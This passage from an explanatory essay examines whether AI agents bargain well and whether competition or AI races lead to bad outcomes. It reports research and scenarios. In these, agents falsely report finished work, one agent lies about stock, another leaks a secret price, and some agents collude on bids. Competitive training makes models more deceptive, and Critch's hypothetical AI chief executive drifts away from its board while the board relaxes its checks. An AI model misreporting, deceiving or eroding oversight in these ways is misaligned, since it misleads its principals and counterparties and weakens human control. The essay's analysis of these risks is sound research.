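Plain-language contracts lowered the success rate on the mutually dependent boards. Both players reached the goal in 46% of those games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a code contract. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed help with four, so they had to make more deals during the game. Players with a plain-language contract proposed fewer than half as many of these deals as players with a code contract. When they turned one down, they nearly always cited the contract as the reason,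 as if it already covered all the help they needed.

On the asymmetric boards, the code contract raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. In about half of cases, the contract had each player pay for the same number of the other's squares, even though only Blue needed help. Red could have asked for more, but it would have had to plan a new route across blue squares to benefit from Blue's payments. Wyse and colleagues suspect that the models often failed to see this. Points contracts, which require no new route, were much more lopsided. In 39% of those on asymmetric boards, only one player was due to receive anything.

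Information also affected who gained. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 on asymmetric boards, the points contract promised Red a net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's chips and position, but only 5.1 when they could not. Red could demand more when it saw how much Blue depended on it.

Broken promises explain only part of the lost value. In another version of the game, players could swap chips on the spot, so there were no promises to break. They still achieved only 81% of the best joint score, although both players now came out ahead on 20% of the asymmetric boards. A larger problem seems to be that the models overlook trades that would help them both. In this version, Llama Maverick traded about three times as much as GPT-4.1 and achieved 91% of the best joint score, compared with 77% for GPT-4.1.

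### Broken promises without a motive

Agents also break promises when they have nothing to gain. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks in which each agent adds one feature to the same software. The agents work on separate copies but can message each other at any time, and both features must work in the combined program. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. In a smaller test, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

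Being able to talk made no significant difference to the agents' success, although they spent up to a fifth of their steps talking. Talking did help them avoid editing the same lines of code, especially when an agent announced a plan in its first message. But some pairs divided up the lines carefully and never discussed what the code should do.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and blamed 32% of them on broken commitments. In one, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the combined program. Its partner had relied on the report and could not see the agent's copy of the program to verify it. In another 42% of the failures, an agent was told its partner's plan but ignored it.

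Penalties, a natural remedy for commitment problems, would do little for an agent that wants to keep its promise and wrongly believes it has. Evidence the partner can check, such as a copy of the changed lines, would help more. A rival could also mistake such an error for bad faith, as some of the small learning agents did with an unfamiliar norm.

### Leaked secrets and unchecked claims

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in more than 2,500 runs. Each agent worked for a different principal and had documents, tools and instructions that the others could not see.

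These agents rarely failed to reach an agreement, apparently producing a valid one in 175 of 180 contract negotiations. But in 73 of those 175, the two sides left joint gains unclaimed. One seller's agent accepted the buyer's first offer even though its files listed another term that would have been worth more to the seller.

Agents also gave away information that a negotiator would protect. In competitive settings, buyers' agents routinely told sellers about their principals' spending policies. One seller's agent had orders not to reveal its reservation price, the lowest price it would accept, but it sent the figure, $350,000, to the buyer's agent while confirming a deal they had already made. These agents got nothing in return for what they disclosed, unlike the parties in the theory of conditional disclosure.

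They were equally careless with what others told them. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent, unprompted, went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Even noticing a contradiction did not always help. In one run, a shopper's agent wanted eight tents by a certain date. The merchant's agent insisted that only two were available and that the rest depended on a restock, though the warehouse held 40. The shopper's agent spotted a public shipping record that contradicted this and asked about it, but gave up when the merchant's agent stuck to its story. Because a sale that met the shopper's requirements had been possible, the deception also lost the merchant a customer.

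Well-designed rules worked better than trying to spot deception. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits an offer without seeing the others, and the highest bid that a principal has authorised wins. Deceptive agents lost to honest ones that bid the most their principals would allow. Nobody had to work out who was lying, because what bidders said about themselves did not affect the outcome. This is encouraging for sales with several competing bidders, but with one buyer and one seller, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still limits what any rules can achieve.

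The models also differed in how readily they worked together against the seller. When their instructions encouraged it, some buyers' agents colluded in almost every market. Agents based on Claude refused, and one of them called the plan bid rigging. Without that encouragement, none of the models colluded.

### What larger stakes could change

Failing to agree does less harm in all these experiments than in the fight over 100. If two agents can't agree on the price of a bike, one principal keeps the bike and the other keeps the money. Neither agent can attack the other, and a binding contract needs both sides' consent. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about what happens when each side can lock in a demand without the other's consent.

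In CT-Bench, Red always opened the negotiations, and under points contracts it secured about 60% of the points at stake even on boards where neither player had the stronger position. On the asymmetric boards, ultimatums came with an average net gain of 7.4 points for Red. These results are a small hint that developers who trained agents to maximise their own score in such games might teach them to speak first and threaten to walk away, tactics that would work only as long as the other side gave in.

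Testing identical models against each other may also make bargaining look easier than it is. In CT-Bench, both players are copies of the same model and may share a preference for even splits or a way of reading a vague promise, while systems from different developers may not. Zhu and colleagues did pair different models, but their agents argued only about price, so they had few chances to disagree about what kind of agreement was fair.

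Most of the tested models were also well behind the best available by December 2026. Newer models may no longer make some of these mistakes, such as overspending the budget. The high rate of agreement in the October 2026 study by Shekkizhar and colleagues is a good sign, but that study also found leaked secrets and missed gains in models much newer than GPT-4o-mini. Its tasks were different, so it can't show how quickly agents are improving.

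Whether the economists' hope comes true depends mainly on which obstacles to bargaining shrink. Agents have already made it easy to find a partner and talk, but they have done less to make claims believable or promises binding. The code contract worked because the game moved the chips, and the auction worked because its rules decided the winner. Outside an experiment, courts, marketplaces or payment systems would have to carry out the deals and enforce the rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that when agents deal with each other across organisations, some failures will be beyond any single organisation's controls.

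## Can competition produce bad results if every AI system obeys its owner?

Suppose every AI agent keeps its owner's secrets, tells its owner the truth and does what its owner wants. Owners still have to decide what kind of agent to use, and the best choice for one may depend on what the others choose. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position: Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this decision as a game of its own. (Tennenholtz also proposed the programs that read each other's source code.)

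In their main example, two owners send agents to bargain over a contract. Each owner picks either a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and strong models create more value for the owners to share. The second owner can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool costs money and makes the bargaining more efficient, but it also shifts bargaining power towards the second owner. After costs, the two owners get:

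| | Second owner: strong model | Second owner: cheap model | Second owner: strong model and tool | Second owner: cheap model and tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First owner: strong model | 3.91 and 4.23 | 3.41 and 4.81 | 2.82 and 4.64 | 2.51 and 5.04 |
| First owner: cheap model | 4.84 and 2.24 | 4.62 and 3.85 | 4.05 and 2.36 | 3.90 and 3.90 |

Regardless of what the other does, the first owner does better with the cheap model, and the second does best with the cheap model and the tool. They end up with 3.90 each, although both would have done better with strong models and no tool. This is a bargaining failure in which no agent disobeyed anyone. But the first owner loses only 0.01, and Madmon and Tennenholtz chose the formulas behind the payoffs, so the example proves that such failures can happen, but not that they are common or severe.

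AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives more familiar cases. A company that switches to a safer but more expensive pesticide may lose its customers to a rival that doesn't. With AI, companies might find pesticides that work better and whose harms are harder to trace. AI shopping tools could make the lowest price so important that employers could no longer afford to treat their staff well, even if customers saved very little. But AI Impacts knows of no case in which this kind of competition has threatened humanity's existence, and notes that AI could also improve such situations.

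### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, describes how ordinary commercial competition might end in human extinction. In the first version of the story:

1. Software companies sell AI assistants that study a business's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the assistants can manage their staff directly.
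2. Businesses that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so almost every industry does.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that can run without any outside help.
4. One of these companies builds an AI engineer that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the companies' human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
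5. Goods become very cheap. The companies abandon banks because they are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. It is hard to win a case against the companies in court, because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
6. Board members start to wonder whether the companies still serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot stop them.
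7. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In the second version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate as well, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract more of these companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. The fourth version starts with automated traders using a new digital currency, and people lose control within a couple of years, but it ends the same way as the others.

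Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce more. If one company refuses to automate, a faster rival takes its customers, so it makes little difference which company automates first or which jobs disappear first.

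War can follow the same pattern. Suppose two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if their sensors detect an attack. A false alarm could then kill everyone, whether software launches the weapons or human officers follow orders to launch them.

If Critch is right, making one company's AI safer won't help much, because another company can take its place. It may be easier to change how the whole group of companies behaves than to change one of them. Critch recommends both giving AI systems a strong preference for human survival and reducing the competitive pressure on the companies that use them. Some robust processes may be useful, such as a proposed market in which private regulators compete to control risks from AI.

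### What Christiano and Critch disagree about

In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that the story seems to need misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what its owners want. Each company in the story roughly tries to maximise production. Shareholders don't want production for its own sake, so it is unclear why an AI that served them would maximise it. An aligned company would also automate, join the web and invest as efficiently as its rivals, but it would use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as other companies did to secure electricity. And if an aligned chief executive saw a disaster coming, it would tell the board.

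Christiano also doubted that competition would force companies to abandon human values. A company that spends some of its profits on people has less to reinvest, so a company that reinvests everything should eventually outgrow it. But he thought preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmic timescales. Competition seemed to him more likely to do harm through war or insecure property rights, and people or their AI systems could try to prevent such harm with treaties.

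Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but disputed that ignoring human values would bring only a tiny advantage early on, when companies were still fighting for position. In Critch's scenario, an AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may stand in their way.

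Critch added that alignment comes in degrees and that small errors accumulate, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Christiano considered Critch's AI chief executive a central example of misalignment because it keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants.

So they agree that competition would push companies to automate and invest, and that people would eventually be cheap to support. They disagree about whether a company must give up some of its owners' control to keep up with its rivals. Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth 100. If a company's board drops its regular checks on the AI, the AI's decisions drift, which costs the board 10. A company that drops the checks while its rival keeps them wins 80 of the 100.

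| | B keeps the checks | B drops the checks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the checks | 50 each | A gets 20, B gets 70 |
| A drops the checks | A gets 70, B gets 20 | 40 each |

Each board does better by dropping the checks whatever the other does, so both drop them and end up with 40 instead of 50. But if the AI served its owners just as faithfully without checks, both boards could drop them and still get 50. If speed mattered less, both boards would prefer to keep the checks. For example, a company that dropped them alone might capture only 55 of the market and be left with 45 after losing 10 to drift.

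Christiano holds that a properly aligned AI would not drift in this way. Critch expects real systems to drift, and boards to accept it because they value speed more. They disagree partly about the meaning of "aligned" and partly about a factual question, whether developers will be able to build AI that stays faithful without constant checks before competition leads owners to stop checking. Christiano wanted more researchers to work on building such AI. Critch thought companies already had strong reasons to make their systems obey, and that an additional researcher could do more good by helping companies and states bargain.

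Another participant argued that a few governments could prevent the disaster. The participant reasoned that the United States, its allies and China control so much of the world economy that they could slow down and still stay ahead of everyone else, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that they were about to die. Critch nevertheless put the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more.

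The last step of Critch's story is hard to reconcile with AI that obeys shareholders in any strong sense, because shareholders also need oxygen. The earlier steps are easier to believe, since they require only that each board give up a little control in return for a faster company.

### When institutions stop needing people

The owner that an obedient AI system serves will often be a company or a government department. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines why such institutions serve people. One reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less obvious one is that economies, states and cultures have always needed people to function.

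Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies sell coffee to people because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI does the work, less of that money will reach workers, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want.

States depend on people for taxes, officials and soldiers. A government that treats its people badly enough risks a mutiny or a revolution. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on taxpayers and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that taxed AI companies and employed AI police might depend on its citizens even less.

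Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could spread an ideology among themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to fix problems in another can backfire. Suppose the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can still buy things, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their profits from automation to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier.

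Competition can produce bad results even if every AI system obeys its owner. One system may cut a company's costs and another may raise a tax office's revenue, both as instructed, while the economy and the state serve people less and less. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot meet their basic needs.

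Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. If one country limits AI and others don't, it may protect its citizens' influence at home but fall behind economically.

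### Losing a job and losing influence

People can lose their jobs to AI without human values losing influence. Suppose a company replaces its ten remaining employees with AI, and its profits double. If the employees own the company, they become richer and still decide what it does. If one investor owns it, influence shifts from the employees to the investor. Human values as a whole lose influence only if nobody receives the profits, or if the owners can no longer control how the company uses them.

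In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that states may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, and that power may pass to a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials. But Davidson thinks Kulveit and colleagues give little argument that these powerful people would lose control as well. For this argument, Davidson sets misaligned AI aside and assumes the systems do as they are told.

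If Davidson is right, the result could be terrible for most people but not a future that nobody wants, because the remaining owners would have what they wanted.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that people would own all the AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will choose to let their systems act on their own, because owners who insist on approving decisions will lose to those who don't. This argument resembles Critch's story about the boards and has a similar gap. An owner can let an AI run a business without consulting anyone and still keep the right to spend what it earns. Mowshowitz also needs to explain why owners would lose that right or become unable to use it.

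One possible reason is that formal rights can outlast real power. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide how to spend the money it collects. English kings did notice they were losing power, though, since Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and a later revolution drove out James II. Kulveit and colleagues cite another precedent, the landed aristocrats who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution even though they started out much richer. Today's capital owners could likewise find that they own the wrong things. But in both cases power passed to other people, so the examples are better evidence that elites can lose power than that everyone can.

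Critch appears to have become more worried since 2021. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. A long interruption could give people time to change course while companies and governments still needed them.

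### Training models to win customers, voters and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a much smaller version of the worry. They asked whether a language model becomes less honest when its developers train it to beat competitors. (The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the name Moloch for whatever perpetuates a system that everyone hates.)

El and Zou had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning version. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict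 what the audience would think of both versions.

The models had instructions to stay truthful. To see whether they did, El and Zou asked GPT-4o to compare their messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles. These are the results for text feedback, where the win rate is the share of contests that the trained model won against its untrained version:

| Task and model | Win rate | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
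|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the invented details were small. One pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78. Training also made both models' campaign statements more populist and their social media posts slightly more likely to encourage harmful behaviour.

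The best-known figures from the experiment make the effect sound larger and more consistent than it was. The abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. Deception and competitive success did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly sold better, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

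The simulated audience saw only the competing messages, so it had no product description or news article to check them against. Real customers can return a case that isn't silicone and warn other buyers. El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. That is very close to the simulated result, but it shows only that people liked the pitches when they read them. El and Zou suggest that training on feedback from real users might reduce the problem, because they can penalise invented claims.

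The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated people. When they replaced short biographies with details such as age, education and income, sales pitches still became more deceptive and campaign statements more populist. But election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

Whether these models obeyed their owners depends on what the owners wanted. A seller who cared only about sales would be largely satisfied, but one who also wanted honesty would be in the position of Critch's board, with a model that had drifted from its owner's wishes because the training rewarded something else.

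El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, but in a real market every seller could use the same training. If two sellers trained identical models, each would still win half the contests. Both would have paid for the training without gaining customers, and buyers would face more deceptive pitches. If only one seller went back to an untrained model, it would lose customers to the other.

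### Changing the rules for everyone

Someone who sets the rules for all the competitors can stop this kind of race. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's automated checks blocked the training. They found no comparable limits on training for sales or social media.

Madmon and Tennenholtz call anyone who can change the rules, payoffs or information in this way a mediator. In their contract example, a platform could ban the price tool. Both owners would then choose cheap models and get 4.62 and 3.85. Their combined payoff would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second owner would be 0.05 worse off than before and might oppose the ban. If the first owner paid the second 0.2 to accept it, they would get 4.42 and 4.05, and both would be better off than without the ban.

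A mediator can also offer money that it never has to pay. In another example, two owners choose whether their agents will negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. They get 5 and 3 if both choose language, 3 and 5 if both choose the structured format, and −2 each if their choices don't match. This resembles the concert game, and if the owners choose at random as the theory predicts, they average 0.92 each. If the mediator promises the first owner 6 for choosing language when the second doesn't, language becomes the first owner's best choice whatever the second does. The second owner then chooses language too, and the mediator pays nothing.

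That solution favours the first owner. A fairer mediator could toss a coin and recommend the same format to both. Each owner would average 4, and neither could gain by ignoring the recommendation if the other followed it.

Finally, a mediator can decide what to tell each owner. A platform that knows what its users like could give developers slightly different hints, so that their agents suit users on average without all becoming the same.

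Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that markets sometimes correct themselves and that a badly designed intervention can discourage innovation. They want better ways to tell when a mediator is needed. Because they measure success by adding up the owners' payoffs, a mediator could help sellers at their customers' expense. They propose including outsiders who would be seriously affected as players in the game.

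Mediators also need power over the competitors. A platform can ban a tool or change its fees, but nobody can do the same to every developer who uses open-source software. A government would be the obvious mediator for the production web, but in Critch's third version of the story, governments compete for the companies' business, and those with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind.

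## Can rival AI developers and states agree not to race?

Rival governments have nobody above them who can change the rules. To slow a race between themselves, or between their companies, they have to agree to slow down and find a way to hold each other to the agreement. How much they gain from slowing down depends on how dangerous the race is.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.

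The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e stands for enmity, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, and suppose that neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both chose complete safety, each would win half the time and there would be no disasters, so each team's expected payoff would be 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The cut is a net gain, so both teams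 make it, and then cut again. Winning becomes less valuable as safety falls, and the gain from a further cut equals the loss only when both have reached a safety level of 0.5. Disaster then happens half the time, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. This is a bargaining failure, since an enforceable promise of complete safety would double both teams' expected payoffs.

A careful team can't do much about this alone. If it returned to complete safety while its rival's safety level stayed at 0.5, it would win only one race in eight. Its chance of winning without a disaster would fall from 25% to 12.5%, while the overall risk of disaster would fall only from 50% to 44%.

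When n teams race, they settle on a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Five teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 choose a safety level of 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. Each team is unlikely to win, so it loses little by giving up precautions. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, the risk drops to 60% with five teams and to zero with two. A higher µ also lowers the risk, because teams then differ more in capability and gain less by cutting corners.

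### When knowing more makes the race worse

Armstrong and colleagues also let the teams learn about each other. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
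| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak expects to lose, so it takes large risks to improve its chances, and if every team turns out to be weak, a team that took such risks wins. When all the capabilities are public, the risk depends on the gap between the best two teams. Suppose the gap is 0.25 and e = 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could overtake it by going just below 0.35, and would rather have a 35% chance of success than let the leader win. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.25, where the runner-up would have to abandon every precaution to catch up. The leader therefore wins with a 75% risk of disaster.

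The pattern has exceptions. If µ and e are both 0.5, the risk with two teams is lower when capabilities are public (67%) than when each team knows only its own (78%). Adding teams can also lower the risk. With µ = 5, e = 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak enough to take risks.

These percentages are not forecasts, because they come from a model in which each team chooses its precautions once and all teams agree on how dangerous it is to take none. Real developers disagree about that danger, and one that thinks AI is safe will cut corners without feeling it has given anything up. Some precautions also make a product better, so they don't always slow a developer down. The model's more believable finding is that races are more dangerous when they are close and the rivals are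 hostile.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology, merging teams and favouring research in which recklessness brings little advantage. They note that secrecy about capabilities may reduce risk in the model but also make trust harder to build. In the model, it is dangerous for teams to know how capable their rivals are, but the parties to an agreement would instead need to know how careful their rivals are. Inspectors could in principle report only on precautions, though they would find it hard to avoid learning about capabilities too.

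### Would a state attack to stop a rival?

A state that is losing the race might try to stop the leader by force. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two main explanations for war to this case. The first is private information. Satellites can photograph tanks and help estimate the size of data centres, but they can't show what algorithms the computers are running. States will know even less if developers keep their best models to themselves for longer, although a few spies in the right project would help.

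Delaney worries more about commitment. The first country to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of all future resources. Delaney puts the chance of this above 50% if a country gets there alone. Nobody could then punish that country for breaking its treaties, so its earlier promises would be worth little. Its rivals might gladly let it build superintelligence if they could be sure of a share in the benefits. Since they can't, they may prefer to attack while they still have a chance, as A did when B was growing stronger. (Delaney calls this pre-emptive war. Political scientists more often call it preventive, and keep "pre-emptive" for a strike against an enemy that is about to attack.)

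The temptation to start such a war depends heavily on how likely the rival is to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a state expects a payoff of 50 if its rival gains no such advantage, 0 if the rival does, and 30 from a preventive war. The state does better to attack if it thinks the chance of its rival gaining a decisive advantage is above 40%. At Delaney's figure of 50%, waiting is worth only 25. But one of Delaney's readers, who had looked into the question, put the chance below 10%, which would make waiting worth at least 45. That reader doubts that superintelligence could reliably disable another country's nuclear forces, and expects defenders to find answers to weapons such as drone swarms. A rival's nuclear forces also make attacking it less attractive. If war would leave the state with 5 instead of 30, it does better to wait unless it thinks the chance is above 90%.

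Whether a government attacks a rival over AI depends more on what it believes than on what is true. Another reader expects superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that spread gradually, as computers did. If so, an attack may never seem urgent. That would make war less likely, but it would not protect a country whose rival really was about to gain control of everything.

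Delaney thinks more openness about AI capabilities would probably reduce the risk of war, but admits that what a government learned might frighten it more. Leaders who sign treaties could also be tested with better lie detectors, or a country could build a superintelligence that refuses to help it overpower others. That refusal would reassure rivals only if they could verify it, and the country could perhaps retrain the system.

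### Dividing the prize before anyone has won

If rivals can't trust the winner to share, they could agree to share before they know who will win. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, works through such a deal between the United States and China.

Suppose two rivals each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would keep 1. Suppose also that both value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. Their utility is then the base-10 logarithm of the units they control, which is 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as having 100 units for certain. An even split would give each of them 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

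A power whose chance of winning is p values the gamble at 4p, and it values 5,000 units at about 3.7. It therefore prefers an even split only if its chance is below about 92%. Its rival's chance is 1 − p, and the same limit applies to the rival. So an even split appeals to both only while each side's odds lie between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range they can still agree on something, but the stronger side will insist on more than half:

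| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least the stronger side would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The paper assumes that the two powers agree on the odds of winning, but they could still reach a deal if both were quite overconfident. If each thought it had an 80% chance of winning, they would together demand about 3,170 units, well below the total available. At 95% each, they would demand 12,620, which is more than the total, and no deal would be possible.

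The assumption about orders of magnitude matters more, because a power that valued every unit equally would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units and have no reason to prefer a guaranteed 5,000. In this model, all the gains from a deal come from fear of losing nearly everything. A real deal would also spare both sides the expense and damage of racing or fighting, which the calculation leaves out.

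### Why waiting shrinks the deal

As time passes, the two powers will learn more about who is ahead, and the table shows why this is bad for a deal. If the odds are even today and will be 90–10 next year, the amount left to bargain over will fall from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side pulls ahead. The Forethought paper proves that the expected amount never rises with time, even if one side is already well ahead.

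The stronger side may still want to wait. Suppose its chance of winning is 90% today and will be either 81% or 99% next year, each equally likely, and that the two sides would split equally whatever is left to bargain over. The stronger side would get about 6,990 units by settling now. Waiting would give it either 5,866 or 9,560, and it values that gamble at about 7,490. But the weaker side would get either 4,134 or 440, a gamble it values at only 1,350. The weaker side can therefore offer better terms today, and both sides would prefer a split of 8,000 and 2,000 to waiting.

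The paper also gives outsiders a reason to hope for an early deal, which is that two powers that each control half of everything leave more room for different ways of life, and for later trades between people with different values, than one power that controls it all. But outsiders include every other country, and a treaty between two powers could divide up resources to which the rest of the world has a claim. The paper's argument that a voluntary deal helps the parties and hurts nobody else doesn't obviously hold for such a treaty. To show that it does, one would have to compare the treaty with a future in which other countries had some influence, as well as with one in which a single power takes everything.

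### Making the split stick

The power that pulls ahead will be tempted to break the agreement and take the other half. The Forethought paper considers several ways to prevent this.

The two powers could grow in step. If one grew too fast, the other would retaliate while the breach was still small. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future. Arms control has worked in roughly this way, using satellites and inspectors to verify missile limits. The United States and the Soviet Union even agreed to limit their missile defences, so that each remained vulnerable to retaliation. The main weakness is that a country might hide the technology it needs to pull ahead until it is too late for the other to respond, and software is easier to hide than missile silos.

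They could also agree for a limited time, say 20 years, and then negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. But a power that expected to be stronger in year 20 would use its strength then, and both might race to be stronger as the date approached.

AI might make firmer promises possible. Each country could put AI systems in charge of retaliation and build them to respond in proportion to any breach, even when its leaders would prefer not to respond. A country could also install a system that would damage its own assets if it broke the deal. In either case, its rival would have to verify that the system worked as described, so the two countries would still face the problem of seeing what the other side has.

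Finally, the two powers could jointly build an enforcer, such as an impartial army controlled by AI systems that both had helped to design. In the past, a force that powerful would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. The paper suggests that AI controllers could be tamper-proof and easy to verify, but this would be hard to achieve with systems whose behaviour developers still can't fully predict. It calls the outlook for enforcement as a whole "more hopeful than not", but warns that leaders may find the best methods too strange to trust.

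AI could also arbitrate smaller deals between people. Suppose Annie and Bob will both have either 100 units or 10, depending on whether some vast new resource comes up for private sale. Bob fears ending up with 10, while Annie cares only about the average. Bob could promise Annie 30 if they both get 100, and Annie could promise Bob 8 if they both get 10. Annie's average would rise from 55 to 66. Bob, who thinks in orders of magnitude as the two powers do, would value the gamble at 35.5 units instead of 31.6. They could choose an AI model in advance to decide which outcome had occurred and whether the deal was still valid. Enforcing the deal would be harder than arbitrating it, because courts often refuse to enforce promises to hand over income that a person may never receive.

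### Signing too soon

Early deals may also be unwise. People who sign them will know less than they would after a few more years of AI progress, and some would later think they had reasoned badly, not just been unlucky. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the nation's wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for almost nothing, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A government frightened of losing the AI race could similarly give up its country's share of the future for far too little.

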